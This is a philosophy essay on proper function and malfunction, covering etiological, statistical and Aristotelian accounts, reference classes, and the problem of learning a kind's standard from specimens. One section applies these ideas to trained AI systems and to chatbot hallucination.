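# Identifying the proper function of AI systems from exemplary and defective instances

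## What a proper function is, and why it is hard to learn one from specimens

The proper function of a thing is what it is supposed to do, whether or not it does it. Hearts are for pumping blood and hammers are for driving nails. A heart that cannot pump is still a heart, and a hammer with a loose head is still a hammer, but both are defective. Philosophers of biology have argued for more than sixty years over what such claims mean and what could make them true, mostly about organs and animal behaviour. The notion also covers tools, words and customs. It bears on trained AI systems too, since anyone who calls a chatbot's answer bad has some idea, perhaps a vague one, of what the chatbot is for. It is not obvious whether a person could work out that idea from good and bad specimens alone, without anyone stating it first.

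The phrase "proper function" comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) defends a technical definition based on a thing's history. The looser sense, "what a thing is supposed to do", is neutral between her theory and its rivals. There may be no single right theory. Biologists use "function" in several ways, and Millikan (2021) thinks it pointless to argue over the one correct analysis but well worth asking which notions are clear and useful.

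### Functions and mere effects

A heart pumps blood and also makes a throbbing noise. Almost everyone says that hearts are for pumping, and a heart that pumped well in silence would not be a bad heart. But nearly every heart that does one also does the other, so counting how often hearts do each will not show which is the function.

In *Function and Teleology*, the philosopher Justin Garson asks what separates a function from a mere effect, and he picks out two features of claims about function. First, they explain why something is there. The function of myelin, the sheath around many nerve fibres, tells us roughly why the sheath exists. Second, they set a standard that something can fail to meet. When disease swells the tiny filters in a kidney, the kidney can fail to perform its function, which would make no sense if its function were whatever it happened to do.

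The explanatory half has long bothered people because it seems to run backwards in time. A kidney must exist before it can filter anything, so it is unclear how filtering could explain why the kidney exists. One family of answers explains today's kidneys by the selection of earlier organisms whose kidneys filtered. For a hammer, the obvious answer is that its maker intended it to drive nails.

A thing can be useful for something without that being its function. Noses hold up glasses, but nobody thinks that noses are for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) says that a theory of function usually aims to distinguish functions from such lucky uses, to make function explanatory, and to leave room for malfunction. None of these aims is universally accepted, and the line between function and luck can be hard to draw. Garson mentions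 a patient whose odd heart sounds alert a doctor to a fatal problem, which the doctor then fixes. The noise has now helped to keep that heart in existence. Most people would still deny that the heart has acquired the function of making a noise, but a theory of function has to justify that denial.

Even after the noise is removed, more than one candidate for the function remains. The heart pumps, which moves blood around the body, which brings oxygen to the tissues. In a healthy animal all of this happens together, and the specimens aren't labeled to show which step is the function.

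### Types, tokens and malfunction

"Hammer" names a type. The hammer in a kitchen drawer is a token of that type, and a specimen is a token that someone has observed. People judge what a token is supposed to do by its type. The hammer in the drawer is supposed to drive nails because that is what hammers are for, even if it has never driven one and is too rusty to do so now.

A malfunction is a token's failure to do what it is supposed to do. Millikan's example is a can opener that will not open a can however hard anyone forces it. It is still a can opener, although nothing it does gives a reason to call it one. She distinguishes defective specimens from borderline cases such as a monograph, which may be only marginally a book but isn't a defective one. A defective specimen belongs fully to its kind but falls short of the kind's standard. Not every failure is a malfunction, either. An unplugged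 lamp gives no light, but nothing is wrong with the lamp.

Not everyone accepts that organs can malfunction in this sense. The philosopher Robert Cummins holds that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system, so a part that makes no such contribution has no such function. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a heart with a hole in its dividing wall that cannot circulate enough blood lacks the function of doing so. Other critics doubt that biologists need the idea of malfunction at all. If they are right, biology may contain no standard for good and bad hearts, although people would presumably still judge artifacts such as hammers to be broken.

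### "Supposed to" without approval

The norm in "supposed to" has nothing to do with morals. Coronaviruses carry a spike protein on their surface, and *A Review of Receptor Recognition Mechanisms in Coronaviruses* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. One part of the protein binds to a receptor on the host's cell. This changes the protein's shape and exposes a second part, which fuses the virus's membrane with the cell's, and the virus releases its genome inside. The spike is for binding and fusing in the same sense that the heart is for pumping. A spike protein with a mutation that stops it from binding is defective, even though the defect is good for people.

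So we can know what a thing is for without knowing whether anyone should want it to succeed. Biologists even speak of the normal functioning of cancers, which some philosophers see as a difficulty for any theory that draws a firm line between function and malfunction. A thing can also be useful without being good at what it is for. Making an excellent doorstop, for example, does not make a hammer an excellent hammer.

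In *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions*, Rubner argues that his notion of function is normative in that it distinguishes function from accident and from dysfunction. This is a modest sense of "norm" that doesn't involve approval. It implies that a thing can fail to perform its function, but such a failure doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to mind.

### The circle

Suppose someone has a hundred specimens of an unfamiliar kind and wants to learn what the kind is for. A sensible approach is to compare the good specimens with the bad ones and see what only the good ones do. But a good specimen is one that can do what it is supposed to do, so she seems to need to know the function before she can tell which specimens are good.

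We can't identify a function just by looking at what most specimens do, because, as Millikan argues, most of them may fail to perform it. The typical mating display might attract no mate, and the typical distraction display might fail to distract the predator. She offers these as possibilities, without field data, but that is enough to show that what most specimens do and what they are supposed to do are different ideas. Looking at the majority also can't rule out making noise as a function of the heart, since nearly all hearts do it.

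We also can't identify the members of a kind by how closely they resemble a few specimens that plainly work. Millikan points out that a piece of driftwood can look very like an oar without being one. A can opener built on an entirely new principle may look like no earlier can opener and fail to open anything, yet still be a can opener. Her point is that no list of visible features determines what a defective can opener must share with a working one to count as a can opener.

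Testing each specimen under normal conditions instead only moves the circularity into the definition of "normal". Millikan asks what the word could mean for a mouse and its habit of running from cats. If normal conditions are those in which the mouse's behaviour works properly, the test presupposes the answer. If they are average conditions, the investigator has to say what the average is taken over, since most of the universe is nearly empty and close to absolute zero. If they are the conditions that mice on average are in, sending every mouse but one into outer space would change what is normal for the mouse left behind. If they are the conditions that suit the mouse best, they include a world without cats. Millikan concludes that only the mouse's history can fix what is normal. Other theorists disagree, but anyone who proposes to test specimens still has to explain what makes conditions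 normal.

This problem also arises with real specimens, such as pig coronaviruses. The transmissible gastroenteritis virus infects the intestine and kills many piglets. A close relative, the porcine respiratory coronavirus, lacks a large piece of the spike protein and infects intestinal tissue poorly. Liu and colleagues treat the second virus as a separately named variant of the first. The second virus looks like a damaged specimen if an observer groups both as gut viruses, but not if the observer puts it in a group of its own. The judgment depends on the reference class, which is the group of specimens against which the observer judges this one.

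The circle may still be breakable, since people do learn what unfamiliar things are for. But they rarely start from specimens alone. They see where the thing sits in a larger system or what happens when someone removes it, and sometimes they can ask its maker. Each of these clues is information beyond the specimens, and it may already contain part of the standard they are trying to learn. For example, an observer who judges hearts by whether the animal lives has already decided that hearts are supposed to keep animals alive.

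### What makes it true, and how anyone finds out

What makes it true that a thing has a certain function is a separate question from how an observer could discover that it does, though the two are easily confused.

Someone can know what a thing's function is without knowing what gives it that function. The standard example comes from medicine. William Harvey wrote, in a book published in 1628, that the chief function of the heart is to pump blood through the arteries, more than two centuries before Darwin published a theory of natural selection. If selection gives hearts their function, Harvey got the function right without knowing what made him right. Some critics have taken this as an objection to theories based on selection. Millikan replies that it would be an objection only if such a theory were meant to report what people have in mind when they use the word "function", and hers is not.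 Similarly, a chemist who says that water is H₂O makes no claim about what people had in mind when they called it water before chemistry existed.

Millikan illustrates the difference with litmus paper. Litmus turns red in acid, and a person can use it reliably without knowing what acidity is, but turning litmus red is not what makes something acidic. Similarly, a neat fit between an organ's structure and some useful effect may be excellent evidence of function without being what makes that effect the organ's function. Theorists who think function lies in what a thing does now would say that Millikan has mistaken function itself for a mark of it.

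Millikan imagines a cosmic accident that assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person. The copy's heart beats like the original's. On her view it has no function, because it lacks the right sort of history, while on theories based only on present features it has the same function as the original. No examination of the two hearts, however thorough, would reveal a difference. So if she is right, specimens can provide only indirect evidence of their function, and that evidence is good only because accidental doubles don't occur in practice.

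The two questions are separate, but what an observer should look for depends on what she thinks a function is. If function depends on past selection, somebody studying a fossil has a problem, because she mostly can't find out what pressures the extinct animal faced. The fossil may be enough if function depends instead on what a part contributes to the whole.

### Why a trained AI system is a hard case

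Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of connected simple processing units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, which is set through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, explains that training algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that it does better by some measure. The quantity that these adjustments raise or lower is the training objective.

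In pretraining, developers train a chatbot's model on an immense quantity of text, with an objective that measures how well it predicts the next piece of text from what came before. Fine-tuning is further training on material the developers choose, such as examples of good answers to questions. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and receives positive feedback for desirable ones and negative feedback for the rest. The feedback may reflect human preferences or, as in mathematics, a check on whether the answer is correct. The developers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web search and a filter for harmful content, to make an AI system. After deployment, when the system is available for use, developers often continue to fine-tune it, so the weights may keep changing.

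Garson remarks that a broken camera is no puzzle, because it fails to do what its manufacturer made it for, but that a kidney has no manufacturer and it is far from clear what could play that part. A chatbot is like the camera in that people built it for a purpose, but like the kidney in that no one specified what its inner parts do. In a network that processes images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, though no engineer gave either that job. A group of units that responds to edges might be for detecting edges, as the heart is for pumping, or the response might be a side effect, like the heart's noise. There is no blueprint to consult, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes the inner workings of such models as poorly understood.

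Even what counts as a specimen is unclear for AI systems. Hearts and hammers are distinct physical objects, so their specimens are easy to identify. With a chatbot, one observer may compare whole trained models, while another may compare single runs of one model, each answering a different question. A model that is a good specimen of its kind can still produce a bad run.

People also have different purposes for the system as a whole. One company may train a model and another may use it to build a customer-service chatbot. The developer may want a model that is useful for many different jobs, the shop that deploys it may want fewer calls to its staff, and the customer wants a refund. A hammer's buyer can also have different plans for it than its maker did, but most people who use hammers largely agree that they are for driving nails.

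The same circularity appears in an ordinary kind of error. A chatbot asked for a source names a book that does not exist, with a believable author and title. The *International AI Safety Report* classes fabricated information as a malfunction, and most users would agree. But that verdict assumes that the chatbot's function is to give true answers. Judged by the pretraining objective, as a guess at how such a text would probably continue, the same output may be a good specimen. It would also satisfy a novelist who had asked for a plausible invented book.

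## Identifying a kind's standard by its good specimens

One way out of the circle is to start by pointing to examples. People could pick out water for thousands of years before anyone knew its chemistry. Maybe someone can likewise pick out the good specimens of a kind and only later find out what makes them good.

### Pointing before defining

The theory behind this idea comes mainly from the work of the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam in the 1970s. They opposed the view that a word like "water" refers to whatever fits an associated description, such as "the clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes". Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that has all the familiar surface properties of water but is not H₂O. According to *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), the standard intuition among philosophers of language is that this liquid isn't water. Yet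 it fits the description, so something else must determine what "water" refers to.

The alternative is a causal-historical theory of reference, on which someone first applies a word to a sample, an act philosophers call a dubbing. Later uses of the word in front of other samples probably help settle what it refers to. Everyone else learns the word from speakers who already have it. "Water" then refers to whatever is the same stuff as those samples, and speakers can leave it to chemists to find out what makes something the same stuff.

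*Natural kind terms again* (Raatikainen, 2021) answers two critics, Häggqvist and Wikforss, who contend that the theory depends on natural kinds having hidden microscopic essences, such as H₂O for water. Many philosophers of science reject such essences, and the critics think that without them the theory must bring back descriptions. Raatikainen is less pessimistic. Still, the objection has some force for things with functions. Hammers share no microscopic structure, so "the same kind of thing as this hammer" can't mean quite what "the same stuff as this water" means.

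Even if the theory is right about water, it gives only a test for whether something belongs to a kind. Muddy water may be bad for drinking, but it isn't a defective specimen of water, because water isn't supposed to do anything. Someone who wants a standard has to point to good specimens, and needs a way to identify them without already knowing the standard.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks we can identify morally good people directly through admiration, without relying on a description. In *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, Zagzebski (2010) proposes to define the main moral concepts, including virtue, duty and the good life, by reference to these exemplars. A good person is a person like *that*, just as water is liquid like *that*. We then study exemplars to learn what the virtues are, a process that Zagzebski compares, in *Virtue Theory and Exemplars*, with the discovery that water is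 H₂O. She later developed the idea in a book, *Exemplarist Moral Theory*. In a review of the book, Birondo (2017) notes that exemplars are people we admire "upon reflection", and that contempt, the opposite emotion, is also central to the theory.

The method is appealing because people often agree about whom they admire without agreeing on a definition of virtue. Some documents about how an AI system should behave use a human exemplar in much the same way. But Prospect's *Are moral philosophers forming their theories back to front?*, which sets out the method for general readers, concedes that an admirable person's psychology is far more complex than the structure of water and that exemplars differ from one another. The differences between exemplars look like the bigger problem. A daring rescuer and a patient nurse may have little in common apart from being admirable, in which case there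 may be no single hidden nature to discover.

*Exemplarist Moral Theory* was meant to identify exemplars without descriptions, but *The circularity of moral exemplarity* argues that Zagzebski has to presuppose descriptions to do this, which makes the identification circular. A description could enter through the words "upon reflection". Someone who stops admiring a charming swindler has presumably noticed that he lies, and holds it against him. Zagzebski could answer that the discovery changes what the admirer feels, much as a sniff might reveal that a puddle is gasoline, and that this requires no definition of virtue. This reply seems fair, but it means that admiration alone has to pick out the exemplars, so a community that admires the wrong people will study the wrong people, and nothing in the method will reveal the mistake.

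### One specimen, many kinds

Suppose an explorer points at an echidna, a spiny mammal, and gives it a name. The name could refer to echidnas, monotremes (egg-laying mammals), mammals or vertebrates, because the animal belongs to all of these kinds. The philosophers Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the explorer has to name the animal *as* a member of one kind, and pointing doesn't determine which.

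Pointing at more samples helps a little. If a speaker who has named an echidna applies the same name to a platypus, the name can't mean "echidna". It can still mean "monotreme", "mammal" or "vertebrate", and pointing at more monotremes will never settle which. To rule out the two broader kinds, she would have to point at a dog and refuse it the name, which requires already having some grip on which kind she means. For this reason, some philosophers favour hybrid theories, on which reference depends partly on contact with a sample and partly on a description that the speaker has in mind. The description may be as thin as "animal of this species", but the speaker has to supply it herself.

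The problem gets worse when the aim is to learn a standard. If somebody holds up a hammer and says that a good one is like this, the hammer may be good as a tool, as an antique or as a paperweight, and a list of its features won't show which features matter. An admired surgeon may likewise be exemplary as a surgeon, as a colleague or as a human being. Zagzebski therefore needs admiration to pick out both the person and the respect in which the person is exemplary. Perhaps it often does, since we usually have some idea of what we admire somebody for, but such an idea is already close to a description.

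The pig coronaviruses raised the same difficulty, since the one that infects the gut poorly looks damaged only to someone who classes it as a gut virus. So even after an observer has settled which kind a specimen belongs to, she still needs an account of what makes a member of that kind defective.

### The life form as the standard

Aristotle gave the oldest influential answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the goal of an organism's development and the principle of change that moves it towards that goal are both internal to the organism. Plato instead described a divine craftsman who models living things on an eternal good outside them. On Aristotle's view, a mature oak shows what an acorn develops towards, and a stunted oak falls short of a standard that belongs to oaks rather than to a designer.

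In *The Representation of Life*, the philosopher Michael Thompson (1995) revived this view by examining the ordinary sentences used to narrate nature documentaries. A narrator says that the female bobcat gives birth to two to four cubs in spring, while the film shows one mother with three. If those cubs die of distemper, the film-maker can honestly use another family for the summer scenes, because the narration is not about these particular animals. Thompson calls the thoughts that such sentences express natural historical judgments. Their standard form is "The S is F", where S is a kind of living thing, and he calls sentences of this form Aristotelian categoricals.

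Such a sentence is hard to reduce to a statement about individuals. "Man sheds his teeth" is true even though some people keep a few milk teeth, and "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying" is true even though most mayflies die long before breeding. Thompson adds that if the S is F and the S is G, then the S is both F and G. The same inference fails for claims about most individuals. If 60% of the people in a town own a car and 60% own a bicycle, as few as 20% may own both. Repeating Thompson's inference for a species can produce a long description that is true of the species but not of any animal that ever lived.

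Thompson objects to reading "the mayfly breeds" as "the mayfly breeds if nothing interferes", because we need the natural history to know what counts as interference. Bobcat cubs die if their mother leaves them alone, whereas caterpillars live on their own from the start. Nobody thinks a mother bobcat who nurses her cubs is interfering with their development, because we already know how bobcats live. Millikan had the same problem with "normal conditions" and turned to history. Thompson doesn't, because he thinks that natural historical judgments are not hypotheses about the past and that the facts of natural selection have no bearing on them.

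Nor do they contain a hidden "should". The order of explanation runs the other way, from the plain description of the kind to the verdict on the individual:

- The S is F.
- This S is not F.
- So this S is defective in that it is not F.

The domestic cat has four legs and Tibbles has three, so Tibbles is defective in that respect. If the premise were only that most cats have four legs, it would follow only that Tibbles is unusual. Thompson thinks the difference lies in how the general statement relates to the individual. We can't even describe this cat as drinking milk without some idea of what drinking is for cats, whereas what most cats do has little to do with what this cat is doing. He also gives the example of cell division, which is reproduction in an amoeba and growth in a human being. A closer look at the dividing cells would not reveal which it is. So he thinks the observer has already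 relied on the standard, which he calls the life form, when she describes the specimen.

Philippa Foot built a theory of ethics on these ideas in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She first narrowed the rule so that only features that matter to how a species lives can ground a defect. If the blue patch on a blue tit's head plays no part in the bird's life, a blue tit without one has nothing wrong with it. Foot then extended the idea from bodies to reasoning and character. As Thompson illustrates her view, a house cat that can't see a tomato ripening has good eyesight for a cat, but a human being with the same eyesight would be defective. Foot held that a person unmoved by considerations of justice is defective in an analogous way. Thompson points out that this last claim needs much more than the logic of "The S is F", since someone could accept everything about cats and mayflies and still hold,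 with Hobbes, that human reason by its nature serves only long-term self-interest.

Thompson's account doesn't explain how to learn a standard from specimens. He grants that many of the features in a species' natural history must appear in many of its members, and he allows that a person's understanding of a life form may be largely mistaken. But he gives no rule for getting from specimens to any particular judgment, so the observer with her hundred specimens still doesn't know which sentences to write in the field guide. The omission may not be a failing, since his aim was to explain what such judgments are.

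### Boorse's statistical standard

Christopher Boorse, a philosopher of medicine, provides a procedure in *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977). He aims to show that facts alone determine what is a disease, with no judgment about what is good for anyone. His account is now known as the biostatistical theory.

Boorse's account begins with goals, which are results that organisms tend to reach by adjusting what they do as circumstances change. Goals form a hierarchy. Cells make certain compounds, which lets muscles contract, which lets a spider spin a web. In physiology, the highest goals are the individual's survival and reproduction, and a part's function is what it contributes to them. Making noise is therefore not a function of the heart, since the noise doesn't typically help the animal survive or reproduce.

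A single lucky contribution is not enough. If a squirrel caught its tail in a crack on the way to being run over, the tail would have saved its life, but squirrel tails are not for protection against cars. Boorse therefore adds a statistical condition and arrives at four definitions:

1. The reference class is a natural class of organisms with a uniform functional design, specifically an age group of one sex of a species.
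2. A normal function of a part is a contribution to survival and reproduction that is statistically typical of that part in the reference class.
3. A member of the class is healthy if every part inside it is ready to carry out its normal functions whenever they are called for, and to do so at least as efficiently as is typical.
4. A disease is a kind of internal condition that leaves some functional ability less efficient than is typical.

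The words "at least" keep a long-distance runner's unusually good heart from counting as diseased, and "ready" means that a hemophiliac has a disease even if he never gets cut. Boorse admits that how far below average a part must fall to count as diseased is a matter of convention, but he thinks most diseases fall well below any reasonable line.

In Boorse's theory, the exemplary specimen is a composite. There may be no perfect frog, since every frog is unusual or injured in some way, but a naturalist can describe what Boorse calls the species design by averaging over a large enough sample. If a species has several common forms, the design can include them as alternatives, so normal human blood can be A, B, AB or O. Each sex and age group needs a separate design because so many features differ together.

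The theory gets several hard cases right. People who can't make insulin are diseased because human beings typically can make it, but people can be healthy without being able to regrow a lost limb or make vitamin C, since human beings typically can't do these things. Seeing worse in the dark than cats do also doesn't count as night blindness.

Boorse's account also handles the mayfly better than one might expect. Boorse judges a mayfly by whether its parts are as ready to work as those of other mayflies of its age and sex, so a healthy larva eaten by a trout had nothing wrong with it beforehand. Thompson's rule, read literally, has the stranger implication that this larva was defective, because the mayfly breeds before it dies and this one didn't. A defender would presumably reply that the judgment concerns adult mayflies, or their ability to breed, but that reply needs a distinction between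 defect and bad luck that the rule doesn't contain. Boorse's account has harder cases of its own, such as sperm, most of which never fertilize an egg.

### Who belongs in the comparison

Boorse's whole procedure depends on the first definition, and Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, asks what justifies it. If very heavy drinkers had their own reference class, their damaged livers would be typical of that class, and the theory would count those livers as healthy. Boorse will want to say that women and seven-year-olds are appropriate classes and heavy drinkers are not. But if his reason is that heavy drinking damages the liver, he is using the distinction between health and disease to define that same distinction.

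Kingma considers the three words in Boorse's definition that might help. "Natural" could mean that the class occurs in nature, but so does the class of people with pneumonia. It could mean that the class is common, but short-sightedness is common too, and queen bees are rare but surely should have their own class. It could mean that the class is a natural kind, but people with Down's syndrome seem to qualify as much as men do, since each group's visible features result from a shared genetic structure. "Uniform" does not help either, because many diseases produce uniform groups, which is why doctors can recognize them.

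That leaves "design", which Kingma argues can't mean whatever is innate, since some diseases are innate and some animals acquire their sex during life. Defining it by natural selection would be more promising, but Boorse denies that evolution is relevant to physiological function. Such a definition would also have to explain why sickle-cell anemia is a disease even though selection maintains the trait.

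Kingma's test case is homosexuality, which Boorse classed as a disease while denying that this made it bad or in need of treatment. She imagines a rival theory, the XST, which is like Boorse's except that it also divides reference classes by sexual orientation. On the XST, homosexuality is normal for its reference class and therefore healthy. The biological facts are the same on both theories, so whether homosexuality is a disease depends on which theory is right, and Kingma argues that no fact settles that.

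Kingma expects Boorse to reply that his reference classes are the ones that the concept of health involves. A builder's preference for wood over concrete reflects the builder's values, but the concept of wood is still value-free. Kingma accepts this but thinks Boorse's theory then loses its main attraction. Once somebody has fixed the reference classes, facts determine who is healthy, but the theory can't settle a dispute over whether a condition is a disease when the dispute is about which classes to use.

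According to *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture* (2022), Boorse replied that the problem never comes up in practice, because clinicians use the natural classes their patients belong to and don't choose among reference classes. But the paper argues that clinicians do choose a reference class when they define osteoporosis in adults. The usual bone-density score compares older women with healthy young adults. Many women with low scores would count as normal if they were compared with women their own age, as Boorse's first definition requires. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) makes a similar case about low bone density in children, arguing that physicians adjust the comparison group based on what they already know about health and disease.

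Wiśniewski (2012), in *A note on being healthy*, tried to repair the definition with a value-free restriction. He proposed excluding any class whose defining feature causes its members' poorer prospects of survival. This would exclude people with diabetes, because diabetes harms them. Kingma's reply, also titled *A note on being healthy*, offers the class of people with glucose in their urine as a counterexample. The glucose is only a sign of diabetes and does them no harm, so Wiśniewski has to admit this class if he admits people over seventy, even though it contains nearly the same people as the class he excluded.

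Kingma's claim that the facts don't pick out the reference class is better supported than her claim that values do. A choice that the facts leave open could instead be settled by convention, or by which classes make for the best physiology. A naturalist might add that every theory has to start from some agreed cases, and that a theory of health can do so without being viciously circular. With bones, though, it is easy to see how values affect the choice, because doctors presumably chose the comparison with young adults to find people likely to break a hip. Whether the choice rests on values or convention hardly matters to someone trying to learn a standard from specimens, because she can't infer the choice from the specimens in either case.

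### A disease that nearly everyone has

Tooth decay is a disease, though nearly everyone gets it. Under Boorse's four definitions, a condition typical of a class can't be a disease of that class. He discusses this problem and gives hardening of the arteries and enlarged prostates in old men as further examples.

Part of his answer is the ingenious idea that health requires every part of the body to work in its typical way, down to small areas of tissue. Almost everyone has some tooth decay, but no particular spot on a given tooth is decayed in most people. Each cavity is therefore abnormal for its location, even if having cavities is normal. This argument fails when a condition affects everyone evenly, as when polluted air irritates the lungs of a whole population or arteries thicken throughout with age.

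For the polluted lungs, Boorse suggests a further clause, under which a limitation of functional ability also counts as a disease if environmental agents cause it. This gives the right verdict but changes the theory. If everyone's lungs are irritated, "limitation" has to mean that they work less well than they would in clean air, not less well than the average lung. Accordingly, Boorse speaks of subtracting the effects of the environment to find the inherent design of the species. The standard is then no longer an average of the specimens, and someone has to decide which environments count as limiting. The same question would arise for mice without cats and bobcat cubs without a mother. The clause also doesn't cover arteries that thicken from age alone.

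Thompson accepts that a whole species could be diseased. "The human being has sound teeth" may be true even if hardly anyone over thirty has them. But the same allowance would also protect a mistaken judgment from counterexamples. If every known specimen of some animal goes blind in old age, one naturalist might write that the animal sees throughout its life and that a parasite has infected them all, while another might write that it loses its sight in its last year, as the salmon loses its strength after spawning. Both descriptions have the right logical form and are consistent with every specimen. A biologist would look for the parasite, but finding one would not fully settle which description is right, because microbes can be part of an organism's normal life, as they are in the roots of the Texas bluebonnet.

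### A kind with one specimen

Suppose a trawler brings up a single fish of an unknown species, and both its eyes are clouded. If it is the only member of its species, Boorse's average is taken over this fish alone. Clouded lenses are then typical of the class, and the fish counts as healthy, as it would in any other condition, unless the clause about environmental agents applies. If there are other members, the species design depends on them too, and one specimen is no basis for estimating it.

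Most people would still guess cataracts, because other fish have clear lenses that focus light. The guess is sensible, but it treats the specimen as a fish rather than as a member of its own species, which is the qua problem again. Boorse's definition doesn't justify comparing the specimen with fish in general, and that comparison can mislead. Some fish live in caves or deep water, where eyes are of little use, and a defect in one species may be normal in another.

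On Thompson's account there may well be a truth about the life of this fish, even if its species has only one surviving member. He contrasts it with a creature that has no life form, one that forms by accident out of swamp muck and matches him part for part. He thinks there is no answer to whether the things at its sides are arms, badly deformed legs or mutilated wings, or whether its tail is missing, and that watching it for twenty years wouldn't supply one. Millikan denied only that the heart of such a double has a function, but Thompson denies that the double has a heart or is alive, because there is no life form for its parts to belong to.

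Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the theory, since the creature would walk and talk like anyone else. Boorse's theory seems to help less with this case than one might hope, because although it doesn't require a history, it does require a population, which the creature lacks.

### What each answer needs beforehand

On Thompson's view, an observer needs the concept of a creature's life form before she starts comparing specimens. He denies that we get such concepts by abstracting from the features of individuals, because we already use them when we describe an individual as eating or growing. In the human case, an obvious possible source of this knowledge is that we are human ourselves. *Apprehending Human Form* (Thompson, 2007) argues against what it calls an "exaggerated empiricism" about how we represent and know the human life form. On Thompson's reading of Foot, the claim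 that justice belongs to sound human reasoning has to come to us from inside rather than from close study of human beings, and at some level our confidence in it has no further ground. No observer has this inside access to the mayfly, or to any other kind she doesn't belong to.

Boorse's observer needs less insight but must settle more in advance: the goals, the reference class and the cut-off. Boorse says that an organism's highest goals are partly indeterminate and depend on the biologist's interests, though they look like the least contentious of the three choices. He took individual survival and reproduction from physiology textbooks, and he notes that geneticists or ecologists might use other goals. The choice affects how an observer judges a honeybee's sting, for example. A worker that stings a mammal usually dies, and she rarely has offspring, so the sting does little for her own survival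 or reproduction. It does much more for the colony and the genes she shares with it. An observer who had measured thousands of stings would still have to decide whose survival to count before calling any of them defective.

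## Functions fixed by a history of selection

Boorse's observer had to decide whose survival to count before she could say what a honeybee's sting is for. Many philosophers think she didn't need to, because a sting's function depends on its history. On their view, a sting is for whatever earlier stings did that explains why stings exist today, whether or not anyone knows what that was. Philosophers call such theories etiological, after etiology, the study of causes.

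### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

Larry Wright put the idea into a short formula in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives it as two conditions. The function of X is Z if and only if:

- Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

Pumping blood passes both tests because it results from hearts being there and explains why they are there. The throbbing noise passes only the first, since it doesn't explain why hearts are there. Wright wanted the formula to cover artifacts as well as organs, and to suit both believers in divine design and Darwinians, so he didn't specify what kind of process "because" refers to.

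In 1976 Boorse used this openness to construct a counterexample, in which a scientist notices a leak in a gas hose but breathes in the gas and passes out before he can mend it. The gas escapes because of the leak, and the leak persists because the escaping gas kept the scientist from fixing it. Wright's formula therefore implies that the leak's function is to release gas, which almost nobody would accept. Wright later conceded a similar case, in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go. The formula implies that the function of his grip is to let electricity run through him.

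Wright's remedy was to require that the consequence be a "virtue", which for a product of natural selection means that it is adaptive. This works for organisms, but for anything else someone has to say which consequences are virtues, and that is close to the standard the observer was trying to learn. The formula also has trouble with malfunction. Pumping isn't a consequence of a heart that can't pump, so such a heart fails the first condition and seems to have no function to fall short of.

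Most later etiological theorists drop the first condition and say more about the second. *"Why" Functions* (1987), a doctoral dissertation, suggests that an item can meet the second condition if something selects it from a range of options for its effect. The leak in the hose was not selected from rival leaks, and it is not a copy of earlier leaks that released gas. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes much of the work since 1973 as refinement of Wright's idea, though he notes that several of the people doing the work reject this description. Millikan, for one, rejects it, since she denies that her analysis of function overlaps with Wright's at all.

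### Copies, families and derived functions

Millikan's own theory, from *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), begins with copying. Roughly, one thing copies another in some respect if it has a feature because the other had it, so that if the original had been different, the copy would have differed in the same way. A handshake is a copy of earlier handshakes, and a gene is a copy of an earlier gene, but two hailstones can look exactly alike without either being a copy of the other.

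Millikan calls a group of things a reproductively established family if they share a feature because they were copied from one another or from the same original. Hearts don't fit this definition well. A child's heart is not a copy of her mother's, because a scar on the mother's heart would not appear on the child's. The child inherits copies of genes, which help to build her heart. Millikan therefore allows for higher-order families, whose members are alike because they come from things, such as genes, that have the function of producing them.

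Membership in a higher-order family can be a matter of degree. If development goes badly wrong, it may be unclear whether the result is a deformed heart or no heart at all. Millikan accepts such borderline cases, but she attributes the vagueness to a partial failure of whatever produced the item, not to the item's own failure to work, so a well-formed heart that has stopped beating is as clearly a heart as one that still beats.

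By her definition, an item has F as a direct proper function if it is copied from earlier items that did F partly because of the copied features, and if it exists "because (causally historically because) of this or these performances". The words in parentheses mark her disagreement with Wright. She objects that he lets what an organ does now explain why it is there now, and never says how this could work. On her account, living animals have hearts partly because the hearts of earlier animals pumped, so the cause comes before the effect.

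This definition doesn't cover everything that seems to have a function. The immune system can make a new kind of antibody against a germ that no ancestor ever met. Millikan says that such an item has a derived proper function. The immune system has the function of disabling germs, and it normally does so by producing antibodies that fit them, so the new antibody is supposed to help disable this germ. Under bad conditions, the immune system may produce an antibody that doesn't fit, but that antibody still has the function it derives from the immune system.

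Millikan also needs to say under what conditions a thing is supposed to work. She had shown that "normal" can't mean average, or best for the mouse, so she defines these conditions through what she calls a Normal explanation, the least detailed explanation of how things of this type have performed their function. For a mouse's habit of running from cats, the explanation combines some features of the mouse's body and brain with the circumstances in which running saved past mice, limited to those shared by as many of the escapes as possible. Together with the laws of nature, these must imply that the mouse gets away. The Normal conditions are the circumstances the explanation has to include. They include the presence of a cat, since every past escape involved one. Sending every other mouse into outer space would not change the Normal conditions for the last mouse, because it would not alter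 how earlier mice escaped.

### The few sperm that succeeded

Sperm are a hard case for any theory that infers a thing's function from what it typically does. Kingsbury (2023) points out in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function* that most sperm are never in a position to fertilize an egg, even though that is their function. An observer who watched a million sperm might not see any of them fertilize an egg, and might well conclude that their function is to swim.

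On Millikan's theory, the function of sperm is to fertilize eggs, even though almost all sperm fail to. Sperm exist today because some earlier sperm succeeded. Those were a tiny fraction of all sperm, but they were the only ones that passed on the genes for making sperm.

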